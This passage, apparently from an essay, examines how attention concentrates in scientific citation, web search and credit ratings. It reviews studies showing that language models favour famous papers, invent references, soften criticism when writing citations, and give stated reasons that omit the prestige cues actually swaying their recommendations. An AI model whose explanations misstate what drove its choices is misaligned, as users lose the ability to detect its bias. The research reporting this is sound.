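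The predicted skew depends on m, the average number of references in a paper. In the long run, a fraction (m + 1)/(2m + 1) of papers has no citations. Price put m at about 15, which gives 16/31, or 52%, even though the average paper in the model has 15 citations. Among heavily cited papers, those with ten times as many citations are about 117 times rarer. The model counts citations over a paper's lifetime, so these results can't be compared directly with Price's counts for 1961.

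As with hit songs, the skew in citations doesn't by itself show that success caused more success, since some papers are much better than others. To separate the effect of earlier success from that of quality, someone has to change a scientist's reputation while keeping the work the same.

### Whether reputation itself brings rewards

Prizes come close to doing this. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, had appointed as investigators. They matched only papers these scientists had published before the appointment with similar papers by scientists who were not appointed. Up to the time of the award, Azoulay said in The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump*, "You couldn't tell them apart" by their citation histories. Any later gap in citations could not come from a change in the papers.

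Azoulay and colleagues did find a gap, but it was small and short-lived. Under Price's model, a paper that gains extra citations should go on collecting them faster, so the fading suggests that this feedback is weaker than the model assumes. The Scientist reported that the effect was nearly twice as great for papers in lower-profile journals and for younger authors with less of a reputation. Readers seem to rely on the author's standing most when they are unsure about the paper, as the eBay buyers did with postcards they could not inspect.

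The average effect may be small partly because most winners of these appointments were already well regarded, so their colleagues perhaps learned little from the award. The result is less informative about the gap between a famous scientist and an unknown one.

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, the sociologist behind the Kickstarter experiments, studied recent PhDs who had applied for a Dutch early-career grant. They compared applicants whose review scores put them just above or just below the funding line, who should have been about equally good. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. The researchers found no evidence that work paid for by the first grant explained the winners' later success, which suggests that the grant served as a credential.

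But reviewers did not create the whole gap. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant also applied for other grants less often, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* later reported the same advantage for early winners across several funders and countries. I would expect a stronger effect in funding than in reference lists, because money is scarcer than citations and grant panels have to turn people away.

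### Whether online search narrowed citation

In the 1990s and 2000s, journals moved online and scientists began to search for papers instead of browsing printed issues. The sociologist James Evans studied the effect using a database of 34 million articles, citations from 1945 to 2005 and records of when journals went online. According to EASE's summary of *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), he found that as more issues came online, authors cited newer articles and fewer different ones. Evans argued that search and hyperlinks lead researchers quickly to the prevailing opinion. Browsing was slower but showed them papers they had not been looking for.

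Larivière, Gingras and Archambault replied within months in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008). They found that the share of uncited papers had been falling and that citations were spreading over more papers. They measured the share of papers with at least one citation, the share of papers needed to account for 20, 50 or 80% of citations, and the concentration index.

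The two sides asked different questions. Evans related citations to how much of a journal was online, while Larivière and his colleagues tracked overall citations over time, counting those made in the first two or five years after a paper's publication. Citations could spread out overall, because reference lists grew longer and journals multiplied, even if online access made them more concentrated.

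The concentration index can also fall simply because a field grows. Suppose a field has 100 papers, with the top ten sharing half the citations equally and the other 90 sharing the rest equally. The index is 0.028, which corresponds to an effective number of 36 papers. If the field grows to 1,000 papers and the top tenth still gets half the citations, the index falls tenfold and the effective number rises to 360. The other two measures don't have this problem, and they pointed the same way as the index.

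Measured concentration can also fall because uncited papers start to be cited. If one paper has nine citations, another has one and eight have none, the leader has 90% of the total. If each of those eight then gains a single citation, the leader's share drops to 50%, though it still has nine citations. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, concluded that this kind of change was the main reason for the long decline in concentration. For scientists rather than papers, Nielsen and Andersen reported in 2021 that concentration had risen, with the most-cited 1% increasing their share of citations from 14% to 21% between 2000 and 2015.

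*Rise of the Rest* (Acharya, Verstak and colleagues, 2014) defined the ten most-cited journals in each of 261 subjects as "elite". It found that the share of citations going to all other journals rose from 27% to 47% between 1995 and 2013. The team, who worked at Google, which runs the search engine Google Scholar, attributed the rise to search, which had made an article in an obscure journal about as easy to find as one in a famous journal. Part of the rise may have happened simply because the number of journals grew while the elite stayed at ten per subject. But *Are elite journals declining?* (2013), which followed particular journals over 40 years, also found that old leaders such as *Nature* and *Science* were publishing a shrinking share of the most-cited papers.

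Neither result contradicts Evans directly. Readers can stop relying on a journal's name and still converge on the same few articles, wherever they were published. They can also find a paper without citing it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Virtually Invisible* described a Cornell study in which free access brought articles many more readers but no more citations.

In 2021, Evans returned to the question with Johan Chu, this time comparing fields by size, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations, and when it produced 100,000, they received 16.7%. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed little from year to year, and new papers seldom joined it. In the simple network models, a steady flow of newcomers reduces the leader's share, but Chu and Evans argued that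 too many newcomers can protect the leaders, because overwhelmed readers fall back on papers everyone already knows.

### References suggested by language models

The first tests found that language models favor highly cited papers even more than scientists do, although a model can read far more than a scientist can. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements from memory. About 64% of the papers it suggested existed. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors had chosen, and the bias remained after the researchers accounted for publication year and venue.

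In a larger test, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for 274,951 references for 10,000 papers from many fields. About 43% matched a real publication. Roughly 90% of the real ones were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for human-chosen references. The real suggestions also had more citations than an equal number of each paper's most-cited human references. The researchers made this comparison because models might simply reproduce the details of famous papers more accurately, so that the obscure suggestions are the ones that turn out not to exist.

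Newer models invent fewer references, but they still tend to cite papers that are already highly cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models in four fields where the median paper has 50 to 100 citations. The median citation count of the models' real references ranged from 359 to 1,132, and it was lowest for the two models that invented the most references.

Models also soften criticism when they write citations. Liu and colleagues hid citation sentences and had six models write replacements with references. Of the models' citations, 11 to 17% were critical or contrasting, compared with 19% of the humans'. When the original sentence was critical, the replacement was supportive in 12 to 31% of cases. When the original was supportive, the replacement was critical in 4 to 8%. The shift was essentially unchanged when GPT-5.1 had live web search. A literature written this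 way would be more prone to the error Greenberg found, in which objections drop out of the chain of citations.

A model that searches must also choose among the papers it finds. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models ten papers at a time and asked them to recommend the best one for a given question. They then swapped the signs of prestige (venue, citation count, and the authors' affiliations and citation records) between high- and low-ranking papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in 39% of cases overall, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

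Some of those changes are probably ordinary variation, since the models ran with their default randomness settings. But random variation would not explain why papers from the top tier fell from 52% of recommendations to 33% when they lost their prestigious labels. The results were weaker in a second test, where Jinadu and colleagues inflated the prestige of middling papers. Models chose those papers only 1.06 times as often as chance would predict, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than that.

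A user can't reliably detect this bias by reading the model's reasons. When the model was firmly told to judge only the abstract, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 32% to 8%, but the share of recommendations that changed with the labels fell only from 44% to 31%.

Models still favor some papers over others when all signs of prestige are hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, invented new author names, shuffled the years, and hid venues and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short reviews, each citing at most ten papers from a random thirty. The researchers measured concentration by the effective number of papers, meaning how many equally cited papers would give the same concentration. Choosing without preference would have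 given about 110, while the models' choices gave between 64 and 83.

The models mostly favoured the same papers, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. They favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied ones. More than half of the excess concentration remained even with the best mixture of models, so asking several assistants would help only a little. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, but one of them did 41 of the 53 tasks, and the whole test covered a single topic. The test also can't show whether the models' shared preference reflects bad judgment or good judgment applied too uniformly.

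Human reference lists are themselves a flawed standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that they include many papers cited for reasons other than topical relevance. Liu and colleagues found that 7 to 10% of human citations went to the authors themselves or their direct collaborators, compared with less than 2% of each model's citations. A young scientist without famous collaborators might benefit from the models' lower rate of such citations but lose out from their tendency to cite famous papers.

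### Whether researchers adopt the suggestions

Invented references are the clearest evidence that some researchers cite papers without looking them up, since nobody who had tried to find a non-existent paper would cite it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and measured how much the rate of untraceable titles had risen since language models came into wide use. They estimated that four large collections gained 146,932 invented references during 2025. By August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly covers social science and law.

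Most affected papers contained only a few untraceable references, so a handful of wholly fabricated papers can't account for the rise. Zhao and colleagues found that 85% of the untraceable references in biology preprints were still there when journals published the papers.

Suggestions of real papers leave no such trace, so nobody knows how many of them researchers accept. The real scientists named in invented references had 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tended to be by prominent scientists, as one would expect if a model had suggested some of them too.

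An earlier study by several of the same researchers suggests the opposite. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified scientists whose abstracts began to show signs of AI writing, and compared the work they cited before and after with the work non-users cited. The adopters then cited work that was about 0.4 years newer and, if anything, slightly less cited. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, readers who reached arXiv through Bing also opened newer and less-cited papers than those who came through Google.

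The two studies looked at different people. Many of the adopters may have used AI only to polish their English, while authors who leave invented references in a paper have probably let a model choose some of the real ones too. The studies also measured different things, since a new paper with few citations can have a famous author. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, about when invented references began to rise most steeply.

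## Web search: one dominant engine and many sources

A link from one web page to another is much like a citation, and Google's founders used that similarity to devise PageRank, which ranks pages by the links that point to them. Search raises two separate questions about concentration: whether it sends readers to a few popular pages, and why about nine in ten searches go through one company. A single engine could send its users to a huge variety of sites, and having many engines would not guarantee variety, since they could all favor the same few sites.

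### How a page's rank feeds itself

A page's PageRank is the probability that someone clicking on links at random would arrive there next. In practice it is roughly proportional to the number of links that point to the page. A page with many incoming links appears near the top of the results, so more people visit it. Some of those visitors then link to it from new pages of their own, which raises its rank further. *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment* (Frieze and colleagues, 2007) called this a "virtuous circle of limelight".

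The effect of a page's rank on its visits is the easiest step to test. In *An engine not a camera* (2024), researchers randomly rearranged the Google results people saw and measured how their clicks shifted. Whoever sets the order can therefore steer traffic without changing any page.

Cho and Roy, in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* (2004), studied how the loop affects new pages. They found in real web data that popular pages were getting more popular while new ones went unnoticed. They then estimated how much longer a new page needs to find a large audience when search engines put only popular pages at the top. Few people see the new page, so few can discover that it is good and link to it, and it stays near the bottom. Frieze and colleagues report their estimate that this can take more than 60 times as long, so a page that would have become well known in a month could need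 more than five years.

Cho and Roy later proposed a remedy with Pandey and two other computer scientists in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*. They pointed out that popularity is a poor measure of quality for a page that hardly anyone has visited, and suggested ranking pages partly at random. Some searchers would get slightly worse results so that good new pages had a chance to be noticed.

### Why specific questions spread traffic

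Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, in *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006), expected to find the same vicious circle but found the opposite. If people reached sites only by following links, a site's traffic would be proportional to k, the number of links pointing to it. For search, they followed Cho and Roy in combining the effect of links on ranking with the effect of ranking on clicks. A site's position in the ranking (1 for the top) is roughly proportional to k to the power −1.1, and clicks are proportional to position to the power −1.6. Traffic should then grow as k to the power of about 1.8.

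This is the popularity rule from the music charts with the exponent *a* well above 1, the range in which one leader ends up with nearly everything. But in real traffic data, *a* was only about 0.8. A site with 100 times as many links as another would get 100 times the traffic if people found sites only by following links, and about 4,000 times according to the search model. In the data, it got about 40 times. If sites gain new links in proportion to their visitors, an exponent below 1 means that large leads tend to shrink.

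The search model failed because it assumed that every search matched every page. People ask many specific questions, most of which match only a small set of pages. The most-linked site on the web is no use to someone who needs a part for a particular dishwasher, so the engine leaves it out, and a little-known page can rank first among the few that remain.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an engine always lists pages in the same order of popularity, and everyone clicks on the first result. If every search matched every page, the top page would get all the visits. Now suppose each page has a 10% chance of matching a search. The top page gets 10% of visits, the second gets 9% (it must match while the first does not), the third gets 8.1%, and so on. The effective number of pages rises from 1 to 19, even though the ranking and the users' clicking habits are the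 same. If each page matches only 1% of searches, it rises to 199.

Fortunato and colleagues found that search spread attention more than random link-following did. But random link-following also distributes attention unequally, and a gap of 40 to 1 is still large. Holtz found a similar effect on Spotify, where personal recommendations spread attention more than something like a chart did.

An AI assistant should keep some of this spread if it runs a fresh search for each question, but would lose it if it answers from memory or turns many different questions into the same few searches. Because the spread is across questions, someone who asks whether an obscure website is reliable may still get an answer based on the only page that discusses it, much as chatbots relied on one person's site for the American midterms. A search engine at least shows several links to choose from, and researchers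 have found that chatbots give a narrower range of claims than search does.

### Four explanations for Google's lead

Google first beat AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos because it was a better search tool. Vaheesan (2026) concedes this in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, although Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, has backed the government against Google in court. Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had 6%, according to the trial findings collected in the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The concentration index in 2020 was about 0.81, equivalent to a market split among 1.2 engines of equal size.

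Quality alone may not explain a lead of that size. Defaults may also contribute, since a browser or phone uses a preset search engine unless its owner changes the setting. Habit may be another reason, either because switching takes effort or because people never think about it.

The fourth is data from users. An engine records which results people click, how long they stay and whether they come back to try another. Its engineers use these records to choose which pages to store and how to rank them. Better results attract more users, who supply more records and more advertising revenue. In this way search resembles Arthur's technologies that improve with each purchase. The records also shorten the page-popularity loop, since clicks can raise a page's rank without anyone adding a link.

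The data gap matters most for rare questions. If 90 people a month ask Google a question, only about six ask Bing. So the specific questions that send readers to many different websites also favour the engine with the most users. The trial judge found that Google had trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, and that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much.

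### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tried to separate these causes with a field experiment first published in 2025. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They asked some of the Google users to choose a default engine and showed them how to set it. They paid others to try Bing.

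| What the researchers offered Google users | What the users did |
|---|---|
| A choice of default engine, with help to set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then a free choice | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, then no further instructions | 81% switched, and 46% of those still used Bing after two months |

The first result suggests that the effort of changing a setting hardly matters, since almost everyone who had to choose picked Google. But in the second group, two weeks' experience raised the share choosing Bing from about 1% to at least 19% of everyone who received the offer (33% of 58%). Of those who kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Google users had underrated Bing, even though they could have tried it free at any time.

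Inattention partly explains the third result. Among people who stayed with Bing after the two-day offer, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never pay attention to which engine they have.

Google's quality also matters. Two-thirds of those who used Bing for two weeks went back to Google when asked to choose, and even a $25 payment raised Bing's share only to 74%. Other people were close to indifferent, since a $1 payment was enough to raise Bing's share to 31%.

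The researchers secretly reversed the order of the results for some participants using Bing. People noticed, and rated the results as less relevant. Yet Bing's share in this group fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, although the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. Google had similarly concluded from internal experiments that it would not lose much revenue if quality dropped significantly. If users put up with visibly worse results, they are even less likely to leave over a slant they can't see.

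Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to estimate that with Google's data, the share of Bing searches on which people click a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. That is a small gain, 1.3 points from roughly 16 times as much data, and they call the estimate more speculative than their other findings. The judge found that even a little data can help an engine that has almost none. The two are compatible because, in the researchers' estimate, each tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement. If the same curve held for much smaller engines, a start-up with a thousandth of Bing's data would gain about 4.5 points from having Google's.

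The researchers then simulated several policies. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs together would raise Bing's desktop share from 11% to 24%. A screen asking new Chrome users to pick an engine would add only 1.3 points. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but it would cost the average consumer the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. The most promising policy would make Bing the default at first and ask users to choose later. This would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

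The experiment did not cover phones, where switching may be harder and Google's share is nearly 95%. The participants were also richer and better educated than Americans in general, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually easy to persuade with $10.

### United States v. Google

American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but not to protect it by shutting out rivals. The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on that ground in October 2020, and 38 states and other jurisdictions brought a parallel suit. In August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results.

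The ruling depended on contracts under which Google paid browser makers, phone manufacturers and mobile carriers a share of its advertising revenue to be the only preset search engine. The payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs. About half of American searches went through settings covered by these contracts, and another 20% came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, which also default to Google.

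Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 alone. It had begun paying Apple for exclusivity in 2005 because it worried that Yahoo might replace it, and it refused when Apple asked for more freedom in 2009 and 2012. Mehta found that the money also discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Makers of Android phones needed Google's app store, and to get it they had to put a Google search box on the home screen and install Chrome.

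Neeva, a subscription engine founded by a former Google executive, raised money, built its own index of the web and could answer 60% of searches itself. It closed within four years of launch, in part because the contracts left it with only less effective ways to reach users. Meanwhile, Google could raise text advertisement prices by 5% to 15% at a time without considering what competitors charged.

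Google argues that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose the best engine. In the appeal brief covered in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, it said it won "fair and square". The experiment partly supports this, since most people do prefer Google. But it also suggests that the contracts, besides reflecting that preference, kept users from ever trying the alternative.

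### The remedies and how they reach AI

Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December. Google can still pay to be the default, but it may no longer make its default deals exclusive or refuse to pay a partner for carrying one app unless it carries another. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reported that Google must renegotiate its default deals every year, for AI apps as well as for search.

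Google must also give qualified competitors a single snapshot of part of its search index and share some of its data on users' searches and clicks. For five years, it must also supply them with search results and text advertisements, an arrangement called *syndication*. A competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its searches in the first year and a smaller share later, so that it has a reason to build its own system. A five-member technical committee advises on which competitors qualify and how to protect privacy.

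Judge Mehta refused two stronger measures. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome, but he found the connection between the browser and the illegal conduct too weak. The department also wanted to ban Google from paying for default placement. Mehta agreed that a ban could stimulate competition, and that without one, partners would tend to stay with Google because it can pay more. But he feared that losing the money would hurt browser and phone makers, and said he might reconsider if competition did not recover.

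AI gave Mehta another reason for restraint. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, he wrote that no rival had taken market share since the trial, but that generative AI technologies "may yet prove to be game changers". He thought that, unlike older search rivals, AI companies had the money to compete for defaults. He therefore applied the limits on contracts to Google's own assistant, Gemini, and let AI companies that plan to compete in search qualify for the data and the syndicated results.

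The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) objects that the trial never examined the markets for AI products. The judge answered that Google could otherwise repeat with assistants what it had done with search. Waiting for a separate trial could delay a remedy for years, since the first trial took four years to reach a verdict.

### Appeals and enforcement

Google appealed in January 2026, asking the federal appeals court in Washington to throw out the whole ruling. The Justice Department and the states appealed in February for a ban on default payments, but did not renew their request for a sale of Chrome. Both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date for arguments when the Justice Department filed its final brief on October 21.

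The remedies formally took effect on February 3, but in late May Google still did not have to hand over any data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reported that the technical committee had not settled licence terms or privacy safeguards, and that nobody had established which companies counted as competitors. That month the judge refused to suspend the sharing requirements during the appeal, but said Google could ask again once a competitor was ready to receive data, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. GOOGLE LLC*. Google has also complained that the measures proposed by the Justice Department and the states go beyond the judge's order.

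European regulators have gone further on data. In July 2026 the EU ordered Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI companies (ABC News, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). Google must give competing search engines and AI chatbots daily records for five years at prices based on cost. It tried and failed to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026). These are the rare queries on which small engines have the least data. In late September Google asked an EU court to suspend the order, citing privacy, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

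### Undoing a lead

More than twenty years after Google began paying Apple for exclusivity, the payments are still legal and Google is still dominant. Part of the delay is ordinary litigation, but the case also shows that a company can keep its lead after the conduct that protected it ends. Google keeps its data, revenue and reputation, and a browser maker that is now free to choose another engine may well choose Google again.

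Vaheesan concludes that the judge let Google keep the tools it uses against competitors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v Google amicus brief* describes a brief in which eight economists, lawyers and technologists also urged the appeals court to strengthen the remedy on default payments. A ban on these payments would remove Google's financial advantage in bidding for defaults, though Apple might keep Google as its default anyway to please its customers.

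According to Judge Mehta, rival search engines mainly lack data, but Allcott and colleagues found that sharing data would barely change market shares and that rivals mostly need users to try them. Nothing in the American remedies makes people do that. Yearly contracts might do so indirectly, if a device maker switched defaults for a year and some of its customers liked the new engine.

Syndication could also spread users across more search engines while Google still ranks many of the results they see. Suppose a new engine attracts a tenth of Google's users and shows them Google's results for 40% of their searches. On those searches, Google still decides which pages people see. If an AI company used the syndicated results to find sources for its assistant's answers, Google would also decide which pages those searches returned. A user who checked the answers against Google would be consulting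 the same ranking twice.

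## Credit ratings: three trusted judges that failed together

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors bought mortgage bonds that two or three rating agencies had each called nearly riskless, and they treated the extra ratings as independent confirmation.

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch rate borrowers from AAA down to D, which means default, and Moody's uses similar letters. Bonds rated BBB or above are *investment grade*, and anything lower is *junk*. A pension fund that owns thousands of bonds can't study every borrower's accounts, so its managers mostly trust the ratings.

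John Moody published his first ratings, of American railroad bonds, in 1909, and the firms that became S&P and Fitch were also rating bonds by the mid-1920s. Investors paid for the ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. In the early 1970s the agencies instead began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. The economist Lawrence White has suggested that photocopiers were one reason, since investors could copy a manual instead of buying one.

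### How opinions became permissions

The agencies first won customers by reputation, but the law later made their ratings hard to avoid. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed. It therefore had to decide whose ratings counted, and its staff accepted S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Over the next 25 years the SEC admitted only four more agencies and never said how an agency could qualify. By the end of 2000, mergers had brought the number back to three.

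Ratings also came to determine how much capital banks needed. From 2002, an American bank had to hold $1.60 of capital for every $100 of mortgage securities rated triple-A, $8 for those rated BBB and $16 for those rated BB, just below investment grade. Ordinary home loans required $4. A bank could therefore cut its requirement by more than half if it swapped its mortgages for triple-A bonds backed by similar mortgages.

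The law professor Frank Partnoy called ratings "regulatory licenses" for this reason. An issuer that wants to sell to banks and insurers has to buy a rating, even if the rating contains no new information. The government gave the rating agencies much of their default position, whereas Google had to pay Apple and others to make it the default.

The SEC (2025) counted 2.1 million outstanding ratings at the end of 2023. S&P had issued 50% of them, Moody's 32% and Fitch 12%, which gives a concentration index of about 0.37 and an effective number of 2.7 agencies. Most of these ratings are for government bonds, and excluding those bonds raises the effective number to about 4.3. In Britain, the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* put the index at 0.28, which gives an effective number of 3.5.

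These shares differ from shares of web searches because an issuer often hires several agencies for one deal. In 2023 Fitch and a smaller agency, KBRA, each rated all 26 new American bonds of one common type backed by commercial mortgages. An investor in those bonds had at least two opinions, but the concentration index doesn't measure whether those opinions were independent.

### How BBB bonds became triple-A bonds

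In the years before the crisis, investment banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold bonds backed by the homeowners' payments. They cut each pool into slices called *tranches*. The top tranche had first claim on the payments and the bottom one took the first losses, so the agencies could reasonably give the top tranche a better rating than the loans deserved.

The middle tranches, rated around BBB, were hard to sell, so banks pooled BBB tranches from many mortgage bonds and sliced that pool again. They called the result a *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO. About 80% of a CDO typically received a triple-A rating, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official American report on the crisis. The agencies accepted the banks' argument that if one BBB bond failed, another was unlikely to fail at the same time.

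To see how much depended on that assumption, suppose a CDO holds ten equal BBB bonds, each with a 5% chance of failing and paying nothing. The lower tranches absorb the first 30% of losses, so the top tranche loses money only if at least four bonds fail. If the bonds fail independently, the chance of that is about 0.1%.

Now suppose the bonds all depend on house prices. A slump has a 10% chance of happening. Each bond has a 41% chance of failing in a slump and a 1% chance otherwise, so its overall risk is still 5% (0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1%). But the chance that at least four fail, and the "safe" tranche loses money, is now 6.4%. That is more than 60 times higher than before, and higher than the risk of any single bond in the pool.

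House prices had not fallen across the whole country since the 1930s, so recent records were little help in predicting what would happen if they did. Lenders had also started making new kinds of loans with hardly any history. When Moody's rated a CDO, it used the rating it had already given each bond inside to estimate that bond's risk, without looking again at the mortgages. Any mistake in the first rating therefore carried over into the second. In Hardwig's terms, the chain of trust led back to Moody's own earlier opinion instead of to someone with the evidence.

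### The downgrades

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. By comparison, only six private-sector companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) did worse, with more than 80% of the triple-A bonds ending up as junk.

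A bond can be downgraded without losing much money. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later tracked payments on ordinary mortgage bonds issued up to 2008, excluding CDOs, and found that the triple-A ones had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013. That is a high loss for triple-A bonds, but it left them far from worthless. It suggests that the first round of slicing was less flawed than the downgrades implied, and that the worst errors came when banks pooled the slices and sliced them again.

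Even so, the downgrades did great damage because so many investors depended on the same ratings. Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage bonds (backed by loans to riskier borrowers) within a few days in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage bonds and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Investors who could hold only investment-grade bonds had to sell those that had lost that status, and prices fell further. Correcting the ratings could bankrupt people who had trusted them, unlike correcting a song's false lead in the Music Lab.

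### Why the second opinion added little

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that at least two agencies rated most CDOs and that their views "tended to be in sync". By Goldman's rule, the second agency's approval was useful only if it was more likely when the first agency was right than when it was wrong. But the agencies relied on information from the same issuers and on the same few decades of rising house prices. They also used similar methods and earned fees from the same banks, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the others.

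Investors took this agreement as a good sign. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, told the Commission that the stability of the ratings had lulled him, and that the agencies "did a very good job of making everything consistent". He said part of his job was to create structures that the agencies would approve. A method that everyone knows and relies on gives issuers a fixed standard, and they can look for the weakest loans that still meet it.

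SEC examiners found in 2008 that none of the three rating agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage bonds and CDOs, HousingWire reported.

### Paid by the people they judge

The agencies had a financial reason to be generous, so honest mistakes can't fully explain the bad ratings. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* cites reporting that complex products of this kind brought in 53% of Moody's revenue by the first quarter of 2007. An agency that refused to give a triple-A rating could lose the fee to a rival, and the same banks would soon return with another deal. At a hearing covered in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010), former Moody's analysts blamed the bad ratings on the company's pursuit of market share.

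The finance researchers John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared the amount of triple-A debt that one leading agency's own model allowed in 916 CDOs with the amount the agency approved. The agency often approved more. These upward adjustments were largest where the model allowed least, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Trust in a bad model therefore can't fully explain the ratings, because the agency often overruled its model in the issuer's favour.

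However, issuers also paid for ordinary corporate ratings, and those proved much more reliable. Having issuers pay seems to do the most harm when products are new and complex and a few large customers provide most of the agencies' business.

Ratings can become too generous even if every agency is honest. In *rating shopping*, an issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hires the most generous. Suppose each agency's opinion differs from the correct rating by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one notch (a single step on the scale). On average, the most generous opinion will be 0.56 notches too high with two agencies, 0.85 with three, and about 1.5 with ten.

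Independent errors tend to cancel out for an investor who sees every agency's rating, but they hurt an investor who sees only the most favorable one. If the agencies all made identical errors, an issuer would gain nothing by shopping for the best rating. In a 2009 model by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, shopping gets worse as products become more complex, because agencies then disagree more.

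### Whether more competitors help

Fitch grew rapidly in the late 1990s and early 2000s, challenging the two dominant rating agencies, S&P and Moody's. In a 2011 paper, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared the two older agencies' corporate ratings across industries where Fitch had gained different amounts of market share. Where Fitch gained more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default and matched bond prices less closely. They argue that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, so it has less reason to protect that reputation.

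Their evidence is not conclusive. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang argued in 2015 that Fitch may have grown most in industries that differed in other ways, and they found no sign that competition inflated ratings once they accounted for these differences. Even if they are right, Fitch's growth did not clearly improve ratings the way supporters of more competition had hoped.

A competitor with different customers may do more good. Egan-Jones (2026), a small American agency, says investors pay for most of its ratings. The economist Han Xia found that S&P's ratings of companies became more informative after Egan-Jones started covering those companies. S&P may have been more careful once investors could compare its ratings with those of an agency the company had not hired.

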